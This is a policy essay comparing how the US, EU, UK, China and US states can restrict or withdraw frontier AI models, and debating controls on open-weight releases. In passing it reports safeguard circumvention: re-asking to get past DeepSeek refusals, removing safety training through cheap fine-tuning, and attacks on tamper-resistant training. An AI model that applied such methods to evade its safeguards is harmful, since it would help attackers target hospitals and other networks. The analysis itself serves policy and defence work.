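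The best precedent for a developer challenging a restriction is Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. Two years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government should have told Ralls its reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the order. The company had no right to see classified evidence. Courts can review such evidence privately, but then the company and its lawyers can't point out any mistakes in it.

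The June process looks weak by this standard. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The letter instead cited foreign military intelligence, so the company couldn't properly rebut the reason it was given. The government would reply that it had warned Anthropic. An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A court might accept that a serious hacking danger justified acting within hours, but it would be less likely to accept 18 days without written evidence or a hearing.

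Companies also need to know in advance what the law forbids. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody in the industry could reasonably have expected export controls. The New Jersey gun law survived a challenge on this point because a jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a file can program a printer to make a firearm. A restriction based on a published test of hacking ability could survive for the same reason. A company can't check its own model against a classified benchmark, so a law that punished developers whose models exceeded one would be open to challenge unless officials first told them their models were covered.

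It is unclear how closely judges would examine the government's reasons for a restriction. Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon over its "supply chain risk" designation has produced opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude the company's models (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. These cases concern government purchasing, where officials have more freedom than when they forbid a company to serve the public. Even so, a developer with good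 evidence that an order was a punishment could not be sure of winning.

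## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and US states require?

The US government used an export law written for other purposes to take a model offline in June 2026. The European Commission now has a comparable power written for general-purpose AI models, and China's internet regulator can take down a public AI service that hasn't completed a required filing. Britain and the American states have no such power, although British ministers have been considering one.

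| | Duty before release | Power to restrict or withdraw a model | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Notify the Commission of the most capable models, and assess and reduce their risks | Yes, since August 2026 | No publicly known case |
| United Kingdom | None, because testing is voluntary | None specific to AI models | None |
| China | Security assessment and filing for many public services | Yes, over services offered to the public | Sweeps against unfiled services, mostly concerned with content |
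| California, New York, Illinois | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | None | None |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and which could therefore do widespread damage to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. The usual American threshold, which California uses, is ten times higher.

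The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute into the class, for example because of its test results or its number of business users. The class could then include a small model that gained its hacking ability from a larger one. Someone has to notice such a model first, and the Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission.

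A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their training runs in advance, so the notice will often be due before training ends. According to the Commission's published FAQ, developers must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A company that has done these things needs no licence and can release its model without waiting for a reply.

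The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, mainly the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, developers must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The documentation exemption doesn't cover models in the systemic-risk class, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same duties as Anthropic or OpenAI. But the Act doesn't forbid them to publish the weights.

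If these duties fail to control the danger, the Commission may request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

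The process can start with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, in which officials ask about the company's tests and safeguards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make promises offered in this dialogue legally binding. The Commission can also evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and fine a company that refuses access. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. This would partly clarify how much an outside inspector may see.

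It is less clear how much evidence the Commission needs to have a model withdrawn. It can demand risk-reducing measures only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. Article 93's provision on withdrawal doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare treats withdrawal as the most extreme response to non-compliance or serious systemic risk. A company would surely argue in the EU's courts that the harshest measure needs at least as much evidence as a milder one. The company would normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter was too urgent.

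The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows the changes against the original text. The best-known proposal was to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The package did not change the August 2026 start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission's copy of Article 93 mentions the omnibus and still contains the power of withdrawal.

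The Commission does not appear to have used that power in its first four months. That is a weak guide to whether it would, because a case needs evidence and probably a dialogue with the company first. Giving a model away does not exempt a foreign developer, because the Act's definition of making a model available, which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces, includes supply "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission could order a Chinese company to stop distributing an open-weight model in Europe, but it would have more trouble collecting a fine from a company with no business there, and copies already downloaded would remain.

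### The United Kingdom

No UK law requires developers to give their models to the AI Security Institute (AISI), which broke the safeguards of every system it tested and built the Zero Energy range. AISI depends on agreements with companies and, lately, on the goodwill of the US government. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, the minister for AI reported weeks of work with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). AISI was then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

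The voluntary arrangement has produced some of the best public evidence on dangerous models. Companies may also be more open with AISI than with the EU's AI Office, because AISI can't fine them. But AISI can't require access to a model or delay the release of one it finds dangerous. Narayan himself told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own risks.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding New Clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting essential services such as health and energy. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations allowing them to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members, sponsored the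 clause, which the press called a "kill switch".

A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Somebody or something had compromised an important computer system.
- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the problem.
- The result could be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to many people.

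The minister would then have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown. The High Court could have cancelled emergency measures taken against an operator or awarded compensation. These safeguards are better than those Anthropic had in June, when nobody had to report to Congress or justify the order to a judge. But the test required a compromise that had already happened, so it would not have covered a model that had only shown in a laboratory that it could break into a power grid.

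The Commons debated the clause on 16 June, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Peers revived the idea of a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems at the start of September (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The government rejected it about a week later, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still get it or build it elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

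That is a good objection to using the power against misuse. Most models that British people use run in other countries, and a criminal abroad can attack a British hospital whether or not British users have access to the same model. The objection is weaker when the model is running out of control in a British data centre, because turning off the machines might stop the attack. Sobel's clause covered both cases, and the government could have accepted a narrower one.

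In early September, UK ministers were still exploring powers over AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). They had proposed similar powers in August, in amendments to the same bill. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that the amendments would let a minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, limit their use of its products, or disable equipment they already have. The order could stay partly secret, and ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy.

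The amendments are about technology suppliers in general and borrow from powers that Britain used against Huawei's telephone equipment. They could probably cover an AI company whose model an energy firm or hospital uses. However, an order would bind the energy firm or hospital, and the AI company could keep serving its other customers. Such an order would be easier to enforce than a ban on a foreign developer, but much narrower.

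On 19 October the government added a further amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. In a critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thinks the amendment goes much further and would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse. Smith adds that a developer could come under the bill just because a British data centre used its model, and complains that Parliament would probably get only one real chance to examine the clause, on 26 October.

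Neither account mentions a power to withdraw a model. The government plans secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, so the amendment would not create working rules as soon as the bill passed.

Smith worries that Britain will lose access to the best models because of regulation, citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no AI-specific rule on releases, so its 7% must come from other laws or commercial decisions. The gap of four percentage points between the UK and the EU is therefore a better guide to the effect of EU AI law than the full 11%, though it may also include the effects of EU competition and privacy rules.

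### China

China comes closest to requiring permission before release, but its rules mostly concern the content AI services produce for the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or "mobilise society". In practice this covers most chatbots. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use.

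China's filing system is older than ChatGPT. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* traces it to a regulation on algorithms that recommend content. Companies must describe their service, its field of use and the type of algorithm, and submit a self-assessment. Most of the early filings were for recommendation and search systems, and filings for large language models came later.

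In China, a company that offers its own model registers it with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company that builds an application on someone else's registered model usually follows a simpler procedure with a local office. By 30 June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 generative AI services and local offices had recorded 233 applications, according to official figures reported by MLex (2025). The CAC was still publishing new registrations in early 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* records.

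Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang points to lawyers' observations that many firms now only have to register their security assessments with a local CAC office and don't need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan concludes essentially the opposite, based on how officials apply the rules.

Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may take down a public service that has not completed its filing, especially one with many users or illegal content. App stores also have to check compliance before they list a service. A company therefore can't safely launch while its filing is pending, even if officials take six months to act on it. This makes filing very much like a licence for a large public chatbot, while a small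 application that uses a registered model may face little more than a form.

The same guide reports that prosecutors charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic content that the AI had generated. This shows that the authorities will act against an AI service, but there seems to be no public example of them withdrawing a model because it could find software flaws or help design a virus.

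China's rules do not generally stop a company from publishing weights. Whoever offers a service to the public must file, so a laboratory can publish a model for download while a different company files for a chatbot built on it. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* advises that a company running an open-source model for the public, or changing its weights, will probably need the full filing. AppInChina sells help with filings, so it has some interest in reading the rules cautiously, but its advice fits the text of the measures.

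Chinese policy has on the whole encouraged open models. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft survey of the rules up to May, discusses open-source development, computing power and data among the ways the state and the market build up the industry. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models became central to Chinese AI as Chinese laboratories tried to catch up with American ones.

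Since 2020 China has required licences to export some AI technologies, including methods for recommending content to individual users, which gave the government a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The government could extend this requirement to the weights of large models, but so far companies such as Moonshot and Zhipu still publish weights that anyone abroad can download. Under these rules, a country that restricts its own models can't count on China to do the same.

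### California, New York and Illinois

In the United States, only states have passed laws written specifically for frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares three of them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature in June, and a later congressional summary lists it among the state statutes.

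All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and apply most duties only to large developers. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their models' weights. By the time they release a model, developers must also publish a report on its intended uses and the risks they found.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
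|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Filing on the company's ownership | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

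The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The new text drops that ban and follows California's approach of making companies publish and report. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, the year before.

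Under the bar, a developer would not have needed permission to release a model. It would have made its own judgement, and the state's attorney general could have taken it to court if that judgement was unreasonable. Supporters saw this as a minimum that no responsible company should mind, but nobody knew what a court would consider unreasonable. Suppose that a model had a 0.1% chance of contributing to a disaster but was also helping hospitals to repair thousands of flaws. Companies might have disagreed about whether to release it, and they could not have known in advance which decision was right under the law.

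SB 53 still has some influence over releases, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If OpenAI commits in its framework to certain safeguards before releasing a "Critical" model, then releases one without them, California can seek a fine. But the company writes its own commitments and can weaken them later, as long as it publishes the change within 30 days and explains it. A fine of $1 million is also tiny compared with the revenue from a frontier model. The law probably influences developers more through embarrassment, and through the evidence it gives to people who sue, than through fines.

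California's law covers how companies use their own models internally, which the federal preview mostly left to secret negotiation. Large developers must address internal use in their frameworks and report on its catastrophic risks to the state. An official alarmed by such a report could warn other agencies but would have no power under the act to make the company stop.

### What federal pre-emption would change

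Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress pre-empts them.

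The three-year limit on states in the FRONTIER Act's June discussion draft would have applied to laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not to laws on how companies distribute or offer AI products. Future of Privacy Forum expected the three frontier laws to be affected most, but saw difficult cases among other laws. For example, a state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to children, but it might not be able to require the company to train the chatbot differently.

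The July bill would instead override state rules by subject, covering disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as ones the bill is meant to override. States could keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for children and rules for their own purchasing.

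The federal bill would reinstate most of the states' requirements as federal law, and state attorneys general who opted in could help enforce them. But it would count a developer as large only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, while California's test is based on revenue. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years has the heavier duties in California today but would not have them under the federal bill.

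On a plain reading, the bill's list of subjects that states may not regulate doesn't include a ban on releasing a dangerous model. Under the bill, only emergency orders can restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, but that rule binds federal officials, not states. A state could therefore try to revive New York's original ban. A developer would argue that such a law conflicted with the federal scheme, and courts sometimes accept that argument even when Congress has not listed the subject. Lawmakers who want only one authority to decide on releases would need to write that into the bill.

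## Should governments restrict the release of open-weight models?

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger security than some of AISI's earlier ones. In June, the US government had barred every foreign national from using Mythos 5. Five months later, anyone could download a model of similar hacking ability, and no American law could have stopped Moonshot from publishing it.

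Open-weight models are the hardest to control after release, which gives a government a strong reason to act beforehand. But a national ban binds only that country's developers. If the best open-weight models come from abroad, the ban deprives the public of domestic models without stopping criminals from using foreign ones.

### What people gain from open weights

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long promoted open software, gives some examples of open-source AI in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phones without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published the weights, data and training code.

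None of these models is likely to break into a power grid, so they are a better argument against restricting all open models than against restricting the strongest ones. The strongest ones also have benefits. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines, so no patient data leaves the building. The supplier can't change the model or take it away, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a state that holds the weights likewise doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances.

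Open models are also cheap, which puts pressure on the prices of closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the Chinese open model GLM-5.2. In countries without large data centres, open models matter for more than their price. Gomes cites research that found public cloud services with AI chips in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, people have to send their data abroad or run a model that someone else has trained and published.

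Researchers who have a model's weights can study how it works internally, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on this. But even when they can test an open model, outsiders often can't check what it was trained on. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Why supporters want restrictions

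The usual objections to open weights are that users can remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use. But many attackers don't have to remove any safeguards. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks, the testers got past its occasional refusals by asking again. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that it helped with exploits and attacks without objecting.

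The lack of monitoring also deprives defenders of evidence. Anthropic could describe the Chinese state-sponsored operation of 2025 because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company would have had records to examine.

Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues note that people allegedly used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

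Gomes objects that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with only ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a good reason to regulate such services as well, but their operators can still shut down an altered model, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights.

### The 2024 decision not to restrict

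The NTIA's 2024 report listed possible restrictions on model weights but advised the US government not to impose them yet. The NTIA based this advice on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. It found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

NTIA recommended that officials collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act once a risk crossed its threshold. Officials would track, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. NTIA recognised that restrictions work best before any open model has the ability in question. It also admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks.

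That was a sensible conclusion in 2024, when no model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. Since then, the evidence of danger has grown, and the government has become better at collecting it. CAISI (2026) and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

The United States has less power than it once did over which open-weight models are available. When NTIA published its report, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the leading open models, so an American rule could have restricted a model near the frontier. Today the best open models are Chinese, and the best American one is about three months behind them. An American ban would therefore leave the most capable open model available for download.

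### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the gap to companies' internal models may be longer.

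Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete, and estimated a lag of 4.4 months. On these data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about

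2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can. The figure for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Such short trends often break, however.

AISI's July study is the most detailed on hacking. It gave each model up to five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, suited to anyone from a technically minded beginner to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI then ran the models ten times on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance.

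In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to rate GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. AISI's December test suggests a slightly shorter gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since Moonshot published that model's weights just under five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
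|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General | Average of the leading models, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Leading models | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges |
| Barry, November | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
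| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Open-weight models usually trail closed models by longer in hacking than in general ability. In the clearest comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in hacking. The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. Lawfare describes an evaluation in which, on structured security tasks, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models only one or two months older, but it was weaker at finding and exploiting flaws.

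The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. This is plausible because American companies filter out many answers about hacking, which leaves less for a distilled model to learn from. If so, the filters protect people even from attackers who never use the filtered models.

AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap narrowed up to July 2026 and has broadly held since, with a recent lag of 4 to 7 months. OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" in September. If that lag holds, an open model with similar hacking ability will arrive between January and April 2027. These dates are too uncertain to rely on, but they give defenders a better basis for planning than hoping that models with this ability will stay closed.

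### Testing the marginal risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk and found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of them. They thought the evidence then available did not establish a marginal risk for hacking, but they did find one for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce. The answer for hacking has since changed, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows.

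**The threat should be specific.** "Cyber risk" is too vague to test. Suppose the threat is a criminal group that uses the model to break into the networks of medium-sized companies and demand ransoms.

The next step is to estimate how much of this risk would exist without the model. Criminals already had a lot of help by the time Moonshot published it. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

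*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, described attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They combined these with "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models operate hacking tools. Developers built these programs for red teams, the experts companies hire to attack their own systems. Martin reports that the most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission. The Centre added that the tools gave attackers no new abilities.

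A ban on open weights would not have affected the resold access. Without knowing how many attackers relied on each source, nobody can say how many of these attacks a ban would have prevented.

Companies already install patches, require a second login factor and keep backups. The agency thinks these measures still work, but that AI leaves organisations that neglect them less room for error.

Governments should look for evidence that releasing a model's weights adds risk. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. With the open model, a criminal doesn't have to break a closed model's safeguards or buy someone else's access to it, and doesn't risk losing the account.

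There is much less evidence from real attacks. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of 22 September, software makers were issuing record numbers of patches but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November the agency dated the rise in attacks to September, two months before Moonshot published its weights, so other models or resold access must have started it. GLM-5.3 may have contributed, since its developer planned to publish the weights at the end of August, but the timing alone proves little.

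**Governments should consider how easily people can defend against the added risk.** In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee studied the time between when a security fix appears in Firefox's public code and when it reaches users. For six releases of the browser, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per release. Mozilla can reduce this danger by shipping fixes faster, and browsers update themselves, but a hospital that can't easily update its scanners would find it harder to defend itself.

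AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders, so $42 is probably too low an estimate for a real target. The analysis also assumes that criminals can get the computers needed to run such a large model.

On this evidence, Kimi K3.1 Pro probably increases the risk of ransomware, but nobody can yet say by how much. The case for restricting open-weight releases is therefore stronger than it was in 2024, though it is too late to restrict this model because people have already downloaded its weights.

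The test can miss cumulative harm when officials apply it to one release at a time. If ten successive open models each raised the yearly damage from hacking by 5%, no single release would look serious, but together they would raise the damage by about 63% (1.05^10 − 1). A government deciding on one model should still compare it with what people can already download, because blocking it can prevent only the damage that model would add. A group of countries that could restrict the whole series should count the full 63%.

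### Encryption or centrifuges?

Opponents of restrictions often compare model weights to encryption software, and supporters compare them to the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The US government's attempt to control encryption failed partly because foreign companies could sell equivalent products. Controls on centrifuges have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades.

Published weights, like encryption software, are files that people can copy without limit at almost no cost and send across borders freely. A person with the right computers can run the weights the day they download them, whereas someone who steals a centrifuge design still has years of engineering to do.

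But making a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because both require a large facility that few organisations can afford. Gomes cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%, so two governments could watch most of the places where someone might train such a model. Gomes proposes an international body similar to the UN's nuclear inspectors, using chips that can prove what they are running. But older chips can't do this, and smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in a scheme that US prosecutors broke up in 2025.

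Encryption also differs from model weights in that it mostly protects the people who use it, whereas people can use a hacking model to defend their own networks or attack someone else's. In this respect weights resemble centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

The encryption comparison is therefore a strong argument against trying to control weights after publication, but only a weak one against testing a model beforehand. The centrifuge comparison supports controls on training only while training is expensive, and Helen Toner's point about the falling cost of any given ability suggests that it won't stay expensive for long.

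### Between a ban and free release

**Delaying the release of weights** is the most practical compromise, and some Chinese companies already do it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November. During the delay, officials can test the model and warn defenders, while honest users can use it through the developer's service. Two weeks is long enough for a test but too short for many repairs, given that maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. A government could require a longer delay for models that exceed a capability threshold.

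**Downloads for vetted researchers** would preserve some of the scientific benefits of open release, but they depend on every recipient keeping the weights secret. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. It is safer to let researchers run experiments on the weights inside a secure facility and take home only the results. NTIA favoured structured access for researchers when the risks were uncertain. Such access doesn't help hospitals that want to keep their data in-house or countries that want to be independent of foreign suppliers.

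**Filtering the training data** means leaving out dangerous material so that the model never learns it. This is more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer could remove texts on writing exploits, but a model that can repair flaws in code has learned much of what it needs to exploit them.

**Tamper-resistant training** tries to make safeguards survive fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. In simplified form, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

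L(θ) + λH(A(θ)),

where L is the model's error on ordinary tasks, A(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and H is how capable of harm that altered model is. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

A developer can train a model to resist only the tampering attacks it has thought of, and a real attacker can use different examples or train for longer. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can still remove safeguards within minutes. Safeguards on published weights also have to withstand every future technique, because the developer can't update the copies. A rule that allowed open release only for tamper-resistant models would currently, in effect, ban the open release of dangerous models.

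**Duties on hosting sites** could stop casual users from finding a restricted model. NTIA suggested that governments could require these sites to remove restricted weights or limit who may download them. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them altered versions of others, so a site would struggle to recognise every copy. Users could also share the files directly or use a site in another country.

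Requiring companies that rent out computers to check identities and filter requests, much as Anthropic does, might achieve more. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has. Many people who want to run one will therefore rent machines or pay a company to run it for them. Criminals could still buy their own hardware, use a foreign provider or settle for a smaller model, so the requirement would reduce misuse but not end it.

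**Limits on foreign models** mostly address a different danger, that the models themselves contain hidden flaws. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, US officials have considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. They have also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off US access without a licence. Such rules might protect American users, but they wouldn't stop a criminal in another country from using the same model against an American hospital. They could also deprive defenders of useful tools, such as the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its own break-in.

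### Should the US framework exempt open models?

The voluntary US framework of August covers only closed models. There are good arguments for this. Open models usually trail closed ones, so testing the best closed models gives officials several months' warning of what people will be able to download. Chinese companies would have little reason to submit their models anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", both Chinese models. A review that burdened only American open developers could widen China's lead in open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

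Critics reply that the exemption favours the models that are hardest to control. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. The effect seems minor, since the framework asks only for a short review of closed models, and companies can decline it.

A more serious problem is that the exemption depends on how a company releases a model rather than on what the model can do. Suppose an American company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be the first downloadable model at that level, and nobody could recall it. Under the framework, the government would not ask for an early look, though it would if the model were closed and the company could switch it off the next day.

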